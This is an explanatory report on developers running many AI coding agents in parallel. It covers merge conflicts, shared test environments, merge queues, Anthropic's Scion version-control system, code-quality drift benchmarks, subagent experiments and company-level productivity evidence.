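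The table below first lists sessions and projects that people personally attended to, then the usage logs, and then the larger counts, which include background sessions, subagents or agents directed by an orchestrator.

| Who | Date | Model or tool | Kind of count | Number | What the person still checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent | September 2025 | Claude | Attended sessions, two per project | 6–8 | Designs and plans; agents did most of the code review |
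| Willison | November 2025 | Unknown | Attended sessions, all with the same prompt | 6 | Results of an upgrade he already knew well |
| Steinberger | Around the start of 2026 | GPT-5.2 | Projects at once | 3–8 | Important parts of the code, and how the program felt to use |
| Cherny | January 2026 | Opus 4.5 | Sessions on his computer and the web | 10–15 | Plans; amount of code unknown |
| Nakazawa | 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Projects at once | 3–6 | The code, sometimes lightly |
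| Osmani | 2026 | Unknown | Attended sessions | 3–4 | Each result, in time set aside for review |
| Long and colleagues, interviews | June 2026 | Mostly Copilot and Claude Code | Attended sessions | Usually 3; personal maximum 3–8 | Varied; one person read notes instead of code |
| Long and colleagues, experiment | August 2026 | GitHub Copilot | Most agents at once, on average | 2.31 without the tool, 3.25 with it | Progress and questions; no required code review |
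| Superset | Undated | Claude Code, Codex and others | Agents per developer | 5–7 | Code and the running program |
| Jellyfish Research | Undated, over 30 days | Claude Code | Most sessions active at once | 1–2 for 84% of users | Unknown |
| Johnston and colleagues | June 2026 | Codex | Agents running at once, at some point in a week | 3 or more for over 10% of users | Unknown |
| Engineering manager at Microsoft | June 2026 | Unknown | Cloud sessions for small issues | 20 | Unknown |
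| Gas Town's manual | April 2026 | Mainly Claude Code | Agents under an orchestrator | 20–30 | Finished work, and problems the agents couldn't solve |
| Kam's team at Kiro | December 2026 | Kiro | Agents per engineer, including planners and reviewers | Up to 50 | Whether the output was right; amount of code unknown |
| Jozefiak | October 2026 | Unknown | Open threads | More than 50 on some days | Nearly every result, by testing and approving it |
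| Cherny | June 2026 | Claude Code | Agents, including subagents | Perhaps a few hundred in one morning | Unknown |

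## Merge conflicts and shared environments

The agents' changes all have to end up in one program. The number of pairs of agents whose changes could conflict grows from six with four agents to 780 with forty, so conflicts might limit the number of useful agents even for someone who never reads any code. People who have run large groups of agents mostly report that agents can fix conflicts in the text of the code by themselves. They have had more trouble when two changes required the program to behave in incompatible ways, or when agents shared a database, a server or a release system.

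### Four agents in the online shop

Suppose four agents are working on the online shop's code, each in its own worktree. One adds gift cards to the checkout, another adds discount codes, and both rewrite the line that calculates what the customer pays. When the second of these branches is merged, Git reports a conflict and marks the two versions of the line.

Whoever fixes the conflicting line still has to know whether the shop wants the discount or the gift card applied first. On a $100 order with a $20 gift card and a 10% discount, the customer pays $70 if the discount comes off first and $72 if the gift card does. Both versions run and look reasonable. If the two agents had edited different parts of the same file, Git would have combined their work without reporting a conflict.

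The other two agents work in separate files. One is improving a function (a named piece of code that other code can use) that gives the number of days a parcel will take. The other is writing a feature that uses this function to refund the delivery charge when a parcel is late. If the improved function also needs the name of the delivery company, the refund feature will crash once the branches are merged, because it doesn't supply that name. Git reports no conflict because it only compares lines of text. Each branch passes its own tests, but any test that runs the refund feature on the combined code will fail.

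A change in the meaning of a function's result is harder to catch. Suppose the function needs nothing new but now counts working days instead of calendar days. For a parcel ordered on Friday and due the next Wednesday, it used to return 5 and now returns 3. The refund feature adds three calendar days to Friday, treats the parcel as due on Monday, and refunds the charge on Tuesday. Developers often use a fixed number in tests to avoid contacting the delivery company, and a test that uses 5 still passes. The shop would keep refunding charges for parcels that arrived on time until someone checked the accounts.

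| Clash | Does Git report it? | Does a test reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents rewrite the line that works out the price | Yes | It may catch a wrong repair, if someone has written down the right order |
| The delivery function needs new information | No | Yes, if the test runs both changes together |
| The delivery function counts different days | No | Only if the test uses the real function |

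SmolForge's *High-Throughput Agents Need a Routed Monorepo* describes a similar case at Forge, a platform for storing, testing and releasing code that also hosts its own code. Six Codex threads were working there at once. One was replacing the login system, and another was changing where web pages were built, from the browser to the server. Git could report that both had changed the same five files, including the login page. But the new login system also let the server read users' sessions, while the other agent had assumed that pages for logged-in users would still be built in the browser. Merging the text could not settle whether the server should now build pages containing private data, so someone had to decide.

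### What worktrees leave shared

Worktrees keep one agent's half-finished edits separate from another's. They also prevent a smaller problem that nmbr7 describes in *Agent native version control*, where Git's lock makes one agent's commit fail if two agents commit in the same folder at the same moment. They don't stop an agent from harming the repository. In *An outsider's perspective on Scion and Mononoke*, typesanitizer reports building safeguards at the data company Databricks because agents could make Git repositories extremely slow.

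Much of what a program needs to run isn't in Git. Roo Code's *Running Multiple Agents on One Repo Is Harder Than It Looks* (2025) lists local databases, running servers and machine settings. If the shop's four agents test their work against one database on the developer's laptop, any of them can change it for the rest. One agent might run a migration (a small program that changes a database's structure) to split each customer's name into a first name and a surname. Another agent's tests then fail because the old name field is gone, and that agent may spend the next half hour trying to repair code that was fine.

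Servers cause similar confusion because each agent may try to start the shop's website at the same local address, which only one program can use at a time. The other agents then get an error that looks like a fault in the code, or they test their work against a website running another agent's branch.

Roo Code quotes a developer who keeps about five code editors open with three or four agents in each, roughly 15 to 20 in total, and personally keeps them from interfering with each other. This takes up attention that was already scarce. Developers can instead give each agent a container (an isolated environment with its own database and server addresses) or a separate machine in the cloud. Containers take a lot of work to set up, according to Roo Code, which sells cloud agents and so has a reason to say this. Once they are running, agents can test without disturbing each other, so the remaining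 obstacle is mostly cost.

Isolating agents doesn't help when their database changes have to be combined. At Forge, two agents each wrote a migration numbered 0009 because that was the next free number in both workspaces. Git would have accepted both files because their names differed, but the project could have only one 0009, since the numbers set the order in which migrations run. Numbering migrations by date and time would avoid duplicates, but someone would still need to check that the two changes work in that order. SmolForge proposes letting agents reserve a number before they start.

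### Fifty-four attempts to release Forge

A shop can create many test databases, but it has only one live website for customers. At Forge, all six threads drifted from their features to trying to work out which version of the code was official, who controlled the live system, whether another release was running, and what users were seeing. SmolForge then stopped the feature agents from releasing code and left one agent in control of releases. Three tasks finished quickly, and two more were soon ready and waiting.

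Records from one incident show that the system attempted 54 releases over about 28 hours and that roughly one in three succeeded. The attempts took about 14 hours in total, of which four were spent on queueing and checks, one on waiting for access to the live system, and eight on making, verifying and undoing releases. A faster queue would therefore have saved less than a third of the time.

All 13 release attempts that affected eight or more parts of the platform failed, while smaller ones succeeded a little under half the time. When SmolForge later kept releases narrow for a while, seven out of ten worked. After a failure, an agent usually repaired the platform immediately, which changed the main code and made the next release larger and so more likely to fail. One turn of an agent's conversation lasted 7 hours and 23 minutes and included 13 release attempts.

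SmolForge's design sets the contents of a release in advance, allows one retry, and restores the last working version if the retry fails. Any repair must be a separate change. Releases that affect different parts of the platform could run at the same time. The design sounds sensible, but SmolForge hadn't tested it when it published the account. Forge's agents were also changing the release system while using it, which most companies would avoid even with one agent.

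### Dividing the work beforehand

The simplest way to avoid a collision is to run the two tasks one after the other. In the shop, one agent could do gift cards and then discounts, while another finished the delivery function and then wrote the refund feature. If each task takes 30 minutes, the work takes an hour with two agents instead of half an hour with four. Dividing tasks by file alone would have kept the first pair from running at the same time but not the second, because the refund feature relied on a function in a different file. Most of the Microsoft developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed divided work by hand, which is manageable with three sessions.

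Cursor tried to have agents divide the work among themselves. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes the experiments that led to the web browser Cursor announced in January 2026. At first, all the agents had equal status and used a shared file to see what others were doing, claim a task and report progress. A lock let only one agent claim a task at a time. Agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and some crashed while holding it. Others changed the file without taking the lock. Even when the lock worked, 20 agents got through only about as much as two or three would, because they spent most of their time waiting.

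Lin then removed the lock. Agents could read the file freely, but an update failed if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but agents began to choose small, safe changes, and none took on the hard problems. The team finally gave the agents separate roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, workers did one task each without talking to other workers, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue.

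With this arrangement, hundreds of workers added code to the same branch with what Lin calls "minimal conflicts", though the account gives no count. The browser's code was spread over 1,000 files, so the workers had far more room to work separately than they would have had on a shop's checkout page. The browser's automated checks were failing when it was released, so having few conflicts didn't guarantee that the parts worked together. Cursor also used the system to replace the framework behind its own editor's interface, which took over three weeks and added about 266,000 lines. The new code passed the early checks, but Lin wrote that it still needed careful review.

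Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini got a simpler kind of lock to work. His post *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents writing a compiler without an orchestrator. Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) dates the post to 5 February 2026. An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file named after it to the shared repository. If two agents claimed the same task, Git accepted the first claim and the other agent had to choose another task. Carlini's locks probably caused less waiting than Cursor's because each covered a single task, so an agent that failed to release one held up only that task.

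The compiler had to pass hundreds of separate tests, so each agent could work on a different failing one. Once 99% passed, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program. Parallel work stopped helping when they moved on to the Linux kernel. The only test was whether the kernel started, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes.

Carlini split the problem up using GCC, an established compiler that could already compile the kernel correctly. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection of the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the files compiled with the agents' compiler were fine. If it failed, the test recompiled some of them with GCC to narrow down the fault. This let each agent look for a different bug in different files. Carlini still had to search for pairs of files that worked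 separately but failed together, which is much the same problem as a semantic conflict.

Carlini's compiler project used Opus 4.6, took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The resulting 100,000-line compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor, though for one of them it relied on GCC to compile the code for an early part of the start-up. The programs it compiled ran slower than those GCC produced with all optimisations switched off. Near the end, new features often broke existing ones, so Carlini required every change to pass stricter automatic tests, but later fixes still frequently broke something.

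Removing the collision over the kernel required a finished compiler to compare against and a person who thought of using GCC for this. The online shop has no correct version that could process the same orders for comparison.

### Small merges and merge queues

Merging more often can also reduce conflicts between agents. A branch that is 30 minutes old has missed fewer of the other agents' changes than one that is two days old, and any conflict involves fewer lines. Both Cursor's workers and Carlini's agents merged after each task. This requires more testing, since splitting one large change into ten means running the tests ten times instead of once.

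Testing each branch separately isn't enough, as the shop's refund feature showed. A merge queue tests the combinations instead. Gas Town's workers submit their branches to one. Suppose three of them finish the shop's returns form, refund calculation and confirmation email within a minute of each other, and the queue works in the way that GitHub (2023) describes for its own:

1. The form is at the front. The queue creates a temporary branch with the latest main code and the form, and runs the tests on it.
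2. The refund calculation comes next. Its temporary branch contains the main code, the form and the calculation.
3. The email's temporary branch contains all three, so the tests run on what the main code would become if everything merged.
4. A change merges when its required tests pass. If the refund calculation fails, it leaves the queue, and the email needs another test run without it.

A queue like this would have caught the refund feature that crashed, but not the one that counted the wrong days. It also has to reject changes that fail, which Gas Town didn't do on Tim Sehn's first attempt. GitHub quotes one customer, the payments company Block, as saying that the queue practically eliminated the build failures that had followed merges several times a week.

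Changes have to wait in a merge queue. If tests take 20 minutes and the queue handles one change at a time, it can merge 72 a day. Testing several combinations at once, as GitHub's queue does, raises that number, but after a failure, every change behind it must be tested again. If each change has a 5% chance of failing, a queue of 20 has only about a one-in-three chance of clearing without a failure. The queue itself can also break down. mabl's *Reliable builds are the actual unlock* (2026) reports that the testing company has lost a day at a time this way, while its agents' finished work sat unmerged.

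Teams that merge without a queue avoid the wait but risk breaking the main code for everyone. Rush's *Enabling a merge queue* warns that repairs can take hours or even days. Base Power's *Merge, Don't Queue* still argues for merging without a queue because full test runs are slow and expensive. To reduce that expense, the company runs only the tests a change needs. Because agents also write the tests, it still has people review any change to a test.

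The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto has said that merge queues stop working when many agents use them. Danjou, whose company sells merge queues, partly agrees in *Merge Queues Were Built for Humans. Agents Don't Wait*. His *Steve Yegge Deleted the Wrong Thing* argues that a queue should report to the agent which check failed and what in its change caused the failure. The agent could then repair that one change while its purpose was still in the agent's context, and nobody would have to untangle 150 changes that had already been combined. Danjou admits that no queue does this yet, including his company's.

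### Who fixes the conflict

Another remedy is to give one agent the job of resolving everyone's conflicts. Cursor tried this and dropped it. Lin reports that this agent, called the integrator and also responsible for quality, held up more work than it helped, and that workers could already resolve conflicts themselves. In Carlini's project, each agent merged the others' changes with its own before submitting its work. Carlini says conflicts were frequent but Claude could resolve them.

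The worker is usually the better choice because it knows what its own change was for, though it may not know the purpose of the other change. An agent that has just written the shop's discount codes can easily combine its line with the gift-card line, but it may pick $70 or $72 without realising there was a choice. SmolForge suggests that the agent send one specific question to the session that wrote the other change and delay only the work that depends on the answer. If neither session knows the shop's policy, the question has to go to a person.

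Lin's and Carlini's projects show that conflicts didn't stop hundreds of agents from producing code, which was much more than most people expected in early 2026. But neither Lin nor Carlini reports how often agents resolved a conflict wrongly, including by failing to preserve what both agents had meant to do.

### Why Anthropic stopped using Git

The largest test so far is at Anthropic, where the company's own model writes most of the changes. In May 2026, Anthropic merged about 2,500 changes a day into its code repository. By September, it was merging over 30,000 a day and had replaced Git with its own system, Scion (Anthropic, 2026).

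May's figure is an average, but September's may not be. Willison's *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (2026) describes a company chart showing about 17,000 merges a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on the 9th. Unless the rest of the month was as busy as the 9th, a sevenfold increase over the four months is a fairer estimate than a twelvefold one.

By 2025, Anthropic's merge queue had become a bottleneck, according to its chief product officer, Mike Krieger, quoted in Draward's *Merge fast or merge cheap* (2025). At 30,000 changes a day, one arrives about every three seconds, and roughly 400 merge during a 20-minute test run. TechSpot's *Anthropic ditched Git for its own version control system* (2026) reports that a queue that locked the whole repository for each merge no longer worked. Anthropic now does more testing between merging changes and releasing them. Conflicts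 still happen, but the company says Claude usually fixes them quickly.

Anthropic also had trouble with the amount of data Git copies. Git normally gives every user a complete copy of a project so that people can work offline. Anthropic's compressed working copy takes up more than 25 gigabytes, and its automated tests alone fetch the code about 25 million times a day. Fetching all of it each time would transfer over 600 million gigabytes a day. The company had tried the usual shortcuts and at one point ran several hundred internal mirrors of the repository, which got harder to maintain as merges increased.

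Scion keeps most of the work on central servers. A Git commit points to a listing of the whole project, while a Scion changeset lists only the files that changed and where to find their new contents, so recording a small change to a huge project takes little work. An agent can download just the folders it needs, or fetch each file when it first opens it.

The servers also do the merging. In Git, an agent must have the latest version of the main branch before it can push a change to it. If another change has arrived in the meantime, Git rejects the push, and the agent has to fetch the new version and try again. With a change arriving every three seconds, many agents would have to retry repeatedly. A server can instead apply each change on top of the latest version. According to typesanitizer, engineers at Facebook had described this solution by 2017.

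In *More on Anthropic's Scion ripping off Mononoke*, sunshowers (2026) accuses Anthropic of deliberately copying the whole design from Mononoke, a system that sunshowers helped create at Meta. Anthropic updated its post on 15 October to say more about the earlier projects. Agents brought a company to Git's limits much sooner, but if large companies had already solved much of this for thousands of human engineers, it is less surprising that those limits could be removed.

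Seven people built Scion and a new review system, Antique, and finished the move in five months. In *Anthropic's Scion*, Newman (2026) compares this with a similar but harder project at Google, which took a larger team over four years. Scion uses 1/200 as much processing power and memory as the old mirrors, and automated jobs get their code in seconds instead of minutes.

Antique replaced ordinary pull requests for nearly all of Anthropic's code changes between late May and mid-July. The company says much less about it than about Scion. The post mentions new ways of handling large amounts of reviewed code, but the published figures don't show how many changes a person read, or how closely.

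Testing after the merge also makes some faults harder to trace. Suppose a test fails and any of the last 400 changes could be the cause. Finding it by repeatedly testing half of the remaining changes takes about nine runs, or three hours if each takes 20 minutes and they run one after another. By then, another 3,600 changes have merged. The search takes longer if the failure comes from two changes that are harmless separately.

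Scion shows that one company's servers can accept 30,000 changes in a day. Like other companies' counts of code, that number is weak evidence of quality. For example, if an agent merged the shop's faulty refund feature on Monday and a fix on Tuesday, the total would go up by two.

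## What happened to code quality and finished output

Merge counts would also keep rising if each change worked on its own but the program as a whole became harder to maintain. People who run many agents generally claim that they get more useful software, and that the code stays good even though they read less of it. A fair amount of evidence exists on AI-written code and companies' output, but most of it compares using agents with using none, and little of it compares using several agents with using one.

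### Four price functions in one shop

Suppose four agents work in parallel on the online shop's order page, returns form, confirmation email and monthly sales report. The shop stores prices in whole cents, so each agent needs a helper function that turns 4200 into $42.00. None exists yet, so each agent writes one, in a separate folder and under a different name. All four functions are correct, the tests pass, and Git merges the branches without a conflict.

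A year later the shop starts selling in Japan. The yen has no cents, so the code must stop dividing by 100 for Japanese orders. The developer asks an agent to fix this, and it corrects the three functions that have "price" in their names. It misses the fourth, which is in the email code and has a different name, so the shop tells a customer who paid ¥4,200 that they paid ¥42.

Quality drift is the gradual worsening of a codebase through duplication, bloat or inconsistent design as changes accumulate. Each agent solves its own task, and the tests for that task can pass even if the agent duplicates existing code. Agents also imitate the code they read, so if a codebase calculates prices in several places, the next agent that needs a price may copy whichever version it finds first.

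Running agents in parallel makes this harder to avoid. If one agent had done the four tasks in order, the first price function would already have been in the code when it started the second task, and the agent could have found it if it had looked. Four agents in separate worktrees can't see each other's functions until the branches merge.

### Agents that extend their own code

Code can drift even when only one agent works on it at a time. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 36 programs to build in stages, 196 in total, without showing them the tests. One program searches source code. At first it only has to handle Python files, then two more languages, then searches by code structure, and so on. An agent that wrote everything around Python at the start has to rewrite a lot later. Each stage begins in a new session with the existing code but no memory of the earlier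 conversation, much as if another agent had taken over.

The benchmark measures code quality by verbosity and erosion. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match known wasteful patterns. Erosion measures how much of a program's complexity is concentrated in a few complicated functions. Each function's weight is its complexity (roughly the number of separate paths through it) times the square root of its length in lines. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with complexity above 10.

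For example, a program might have one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 16, and four functions of 16 lines, each with a complexity of 5. The large function weighs 160 and the small ones weigh 20 each, so erosion is 160 out of 240, or 67%. Erosion averaged 68% in the agents' code and 34% in 473 open-source Python projects. Verbosity averaged 44% for the agents and 19% for the projects.

Erosion rose over time in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Erosion also rose in 53% of the human-written open-source projects, but the agents' code worsened several times as fast per step. This comparison of speed is a little unfair to the agents because each benchmark stage adds a substantial feature to a young program, whereas many of the projects were large and established, so one change had less effect on the average.

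Orlanski, in *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers*, blames a habit of copying and patching code instead of reorganising it. In one program written by Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. The function had to read seven command-line options, and the agent wrote nearly the same pair of branches for each one instead of making a helper function. A single agent could therefore also have written the four price functions.

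Telling agents to write better code improves its quality more than it slows the decline in quality over time. A prompt that listed bad habits to avoid cut GPT-5.5's erosion from 49% to 21% and its verbosity from 32% to 21%, but for most models quality still got worse from stage to stage. GPT-5.5's program also passed every test at fewer stages with the prompt, 9.2% compared with 14.8% without it.

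The best newer models write less bloated code. On the leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* in November 2026, GPT-6 Astra at a high effort setting had a verbosity of 16%, below the average for the open-source projects, but its erosion was still 56%. At medium effort, its verbosity was 23% and its erosion was 70%. GPT-6 Sol did worse than the older GPT-5.5 on both measures. These are averages over whole runs, so they don't show whether the newer models' code still deteriorates as it grows.

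Nobody in SlopCodeBench reviewed the code or asked an agent to tidy it up, so its results are evidence of what happens when a developer only checks whether the tests pass. Boris Cherny, by contrast, had a subagent simplify each finished change, and a team could also schedule regular clean-ups.

### Projects before and after they adopted agents

Maintainers of real projects can clean up their code, but it has still become more complex. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) compared open-source projects that adopted coding agents with projects that didn't, month by month. It used SonarQube, a program that inspects code automatically, to estimate how hard the code was to follow.

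In projects whose first AI tool was an agent, monthly commits rose by 36% and added lines by 77%, while complexity rose by 35%. Duplication rose by 8%, which could be chance. In projects that already used AI in their code editors, commits and added lines hardly changed after they adopted agents, but complexity rose by 43%, so the extra complexity probably isn't just a result of writing more code. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), an earlier study of the Cursor editor, also found a short-term gain in speed and a longer-term rise in complexity.

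Written instructions for agents may limit the decline in code quality. In *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026), quality fell less after adoption in projects with more developed instruction files, and these projects also added more code (up 69%, against 48% for those with the most basic files). In the shop, a line giving the location of the price function would have prevented duplicates if someone had written the function before the four agents started. Teams that write good instructions may also be more careful in general or use better models, so the files may not account for the whole difference.

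Reverts, which undo a change after it has merged, are a more direct sign of failure than complexity. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 37,623 pull requests by five coding agents, from December 2024 to July 2025, with a matched set by people. Projects reverted 6.1% of Codex's pull requests, about half the rate for people's, but the results varied by agent. Overall, the agents' code was also less likely than people's to contain patterns associated with security problems, such as passwords written into the code.

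These results suggest that a single agent-written change can be as safe as a person's, or safer, even if many such changes together leave the codebase harder to work on. But most of the data comes from before developers commonly ran agents in parallel, and people probably gave agents easier tasks than the ones they did themselves.

Broader surveys are less reassuring. Dubach's *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* reports that DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, links AI use to both faster delivery and less stable releases. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) covers a survey in which the main bottleneck had moved from writing code to debugging, understanding and maintaining it. Undo, which sells debugging tools, paid for that survey.

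All of this evidence is about AI-written code in general. If a project's code became more complex after it adopted agents, one heavily used agent could have caused that as easily as five running in parallel.

### Subagents on a single program

An experiment from November 2026 isolated the effect of extra agents, though only for agents working on the same program. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) had Codex build whole programs, either alone or with permission to start subagents. They drew 30 tasks at random from each of two benchmarks. In NL2Repo, the agent builds a Python library from a written specification. In ProgramBench, the agent can run a finished program but can't see its source code, and has to write a program that behaves the same way. Hidden tests measure how much of the result works.

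| Benchmark and model | Tests passed by one agent | Tests passed with subagents | Cost compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | 3.8 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | 3.2 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | 3.1 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | 2.6 times |

In tests by Lyu and colleagues, subagents improved results by 1.2 to 4.7 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost of a single agent. More than half of the largest gain came from one task out of 30. Chance also affected the results, and two runs of the same setup on the same task differed by about seven points on average. When the setups were compared at equal cost, a single agent did as well or better.

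Subagents didn't save much time on ProgramBench either, where runs with GPT-5.6 Sol took about 40 minutes with or without them. The hidden tests run the whole program, so none pass until the main agent has connected the pieces, which it did later in runs with subagents. On NL2Repo, where the tests check each module separately, subagents cut the average run from 27 minutes to 19.

The gains were larger on hard tasks, mainly because an agent working alone stopped checking too soon. Lyu and colleagues read 17 of these runs, and in every one the agent stopped right after a check passed. In one case it had built a database tool without connecting it to a database. Using subagents led to more checking, but so did adding one sentence to a single agent's instructions, telling it to try out the original program thoroughly before writing its own. Over 16 hard tasks, subagents added 8.8 points and raised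 the cost by 275%, while the extra sentence added 6.7 points and raised it by 50%.

GPT-6.1 Sol worked longer before stopping and left less for subagents to improve. The average benefit of subagents on the 16 hard tasks fell from 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 6.0 with GPT-6 Sol and 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol. But on the ten of those tasks that were in the random sample, the median gain rose from 2.0 to 5.6 to 8.4 points. Newer models clearly do better alone, but it is less certain that subagents are becoming useless.

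Delegation also helped when an agent got stuck in a long session. Lyu and colleagues let agents work on three hard programs for up to 20 hours, and a single agent tended to keep making small edits to the same code. Restarting the agent with an empty conversation sped it up, and a subagent already starts with one. At equal cost, though, restarting a single agent helped about as much as using subagents.

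The effect on code structure goes against the simplest version of the argument about drift. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a single agent wrote a file-comparison program as nearly one block of 7,728 lines in one file. The group of agents had to divide the program in order to divide the work, and wrote 22 files with generally shorter and simpler functions. The main agent was instructed to give each subagent its own part, which is more coordination than the shop's four agents had.

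But the groups of agents were more likely to break things where parts of the program met. While building a compiler, the main agent added an error check that rejected any program with a line break after quoted text, which is how every import line ends. It then ran 27 checks, all on one-line programs, and didn't notice the problem. Two of the 30 long runs with subagents ended with a program that couldn't build, compared with none of the 38 by single agents.

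Opus 5.5 showed a similar pattern in a smaller test on Claude Code. It gained 13 to 19 points on three hard ProgramBench tasks where it used several subagents, and almost nothing on the easier ones. Subagents didn't help on NL2Repo.

The experiment had no unrelated tasks and no person who had to check the results, so these results don't show what happens when a developer runs separate tasks in parallel. A developer with three sessions wants to finish three jobs sooner, and doesn't expect running them together to improve any of them. Three unrelated 30-minute tasks take 90 minutes one after another and 30 minutes side by side, for about the same number of tokens.

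### More code at 718 companies, but not clearly more finished work

The best evidence on finished output comes from company-level data. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used Jellyfish's records of coding, project tracking and calendars at 718 companies from January 2021 to March 2026. They compared changes at companies that adopted AI tools with changes over the same period at companies that adopted them later or not at all.

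After companies adopted coding agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Chen and Stratton measured finished output by counting resolved issues, which are pieces of work that have reached users, and completed epics, which are whole features or projects. Both rose slightly, but the increases could be due to chance. The estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%.

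Chen and Stratton predicted how long each issue would take an engineer and found no sign that issues had grown once companies had agents, so the flat count doesn't seem to hide progress on bigger issues. They place the bottleneck in code review, where reviews took longer, more pull requests needed revisions, and reviewers wrote more comments. This matches what He and colleagues saw at a single company, except that its reviewers coped partly by letting more code through unread.

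The records end in March 2026, so they mostly cover older models and companies that had only recently adopted agents. They also average over everyone at a company, including people who never used the tools. A few developers running five sessions each could have finished far more work without noticeably changing the company's total. Even so, if 30% more code yields at most 12% more finished work, there is reason to doubt any claim based on the amount of code alone.

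### Salesforce's figures

Salesforce, the business software company, reports much larger gains. In spring 2026 it gave its engineers Claude Code without token limits. It says that in April its developers each completed 51% more work items and merged 79% more pull requests than a year earlier, and that by July the increases were 90.5% and 88.1%. Some of its engineers had built software for managing groups of agents, but the figures don't separate their output from everyone else's.

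Its own measure of value, Effective Output, was up 200% in July. A machine-learning model scores each commit for quality, complexity and effort, as a panel of senior engineers would. This is better than counting lines, since a model could score a fifth price function at zero. But it still measures the code, not what customers got from it, and a model that rewards complexity might reward the code that SlopCodeBench penalises.

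Unlike most companies, Salesforce also published figures on failures. Incidents affecting customers fell by 47% per merged pull request in April, but each developer merged 79% more pull requests, so incidents per developer fell by only about 5%. If the number of developers stayed the same, customers had nearly as many incidents as before. That is still a good result for a company that completed 50% more work.

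In one example that did involve parallel work, a team had to move 33 interfaces between programs to a new system, which it expected to take 231 person-days by hand. It wrote rules for the agents, ran migrations side by side in isolated environments, and used reviewers' comments on each pull request to improve the rules. The work took 13 days, which Salesforce calls 18 times faster. That figure comes from dividing 231 person-days by 13 days, which seem to be calendar days. If five people worked throughout, they used 65 person-days, and the gain was about three and a half times.

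The job suited parallel agents very well. The 33 migrations were similar, the old interfaces showed what the new ones had to do, and a correction made in one migration could improve the rest. Datasette's plugin upgrades had the same advantages on a smaller scale. Salesforce sells AI agents to businesses, so it has an interest in reporting good results. It also set every engineering team a target of "exponential productivity" within 90 days, which gives people a reason to split their work into more items.

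### METR's evidence on people who run several agents

METR's analysis of its own staff's sessions addresses more directly what one person gains from several agents. METR (2026) had an AI model read 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven staff members produced in January 2026, and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work. The estimated times were between 1.5 and 13 times as long as the staff actually spent.

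The person with the largest saving also ran the most agents, averaging at least 2.3 concurrent main sessions. The other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. Savings were also generally larger on days with more agents. Seven people at one organisation are too few to settle much, particularly when only one of them averaged more than 1.5 sessions. People may also open more sessions on days when their tasks are easy for agents.

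METR treats the savings as an upper limit because people with agents do things they would otherwise have skipped, such as building tools that are merely nice to have but could take an engineer days to write. One staff member judged that three or four of eight pull requests would never have existed without AI, and these made up 47% of the estimated time. If the apparent saving on such a mix is tenfold and the extra work is worth nothing, the real saving is about 5.3-fold. Epoch AI gives a similar caveat about its own estimates of the human effort behind AI-written code, because without AI, engineers would have built less or built it differently.

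METR's randomised trial has the opposite weakness. It assigned tasks one at a time, so it could miss the benefit of working on two at once. Suppose an issue takes a developer an hour with or without AI, but with AI the developer also finishes a second issue while the agent works. If the developer records the full hour for the first issue, the trial will show no gain.

Measured that way, the gains in late 2025 were small. For developers new to the trial, METR estimated that AI shortened tasks by 4%, with a range from 15% shorter to 9% longer. Some people probably do much better than average, but they are hard to identify in this data. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reports an estimated gain of 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help a lot, and 25% for the developer who gained the most. These estimates exclude the tasks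 that developers held back. They also don't account for quality, which some developers said differed between their work with and without AI.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, tests a design that avoids several of these problems. Everyone was given the same task, making a program for training a model run faster, so nobody could choose an easier one. Each person had eight hours of active time, which didn't include waiting for an agent. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot compared two models and didn't measure the effect of the number of agents, but the same method could compare people allowed one session with people allowed five.

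### What counts of code leave out

The number of lines of code can fall when a program improves, as when a developer replaces the shop's four price functions with one, and rise when it gets worse, as when an agent adds a fifth. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, concludes from Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code that coding agents more than doubled research output (Kwa, 2026). Output needn't rise eightfold, because coding is only part of a researcher's job. This conclusion assumes that the new lines are as good and as concise as those from before 2025, which the SlopCodeBench results give reason to doubt. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with it.

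Pull requests are also an unreliable measure of output. Salesforce's team moved all 33 interfaces in five pull requests, one of which covered 21 interfaces. Another team could have opened 33 pull requests for the same result. The number of tickets can also grow during a project. Sev describes projects that quickly went from five tasks to 15 as engineers explored more options, which made progress reports unreliable and left a manager struggling to keep track.

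The totals also include repairs. Suppose the shop used to merge 10 pull requests a week, one of which fixed a recent mistake. With agents, it merges 20, of which seven fix recent mistakes and five add features nobody asked for. The count has doubled, but the number of new changes somebody wanted has fallen from nine to eight.

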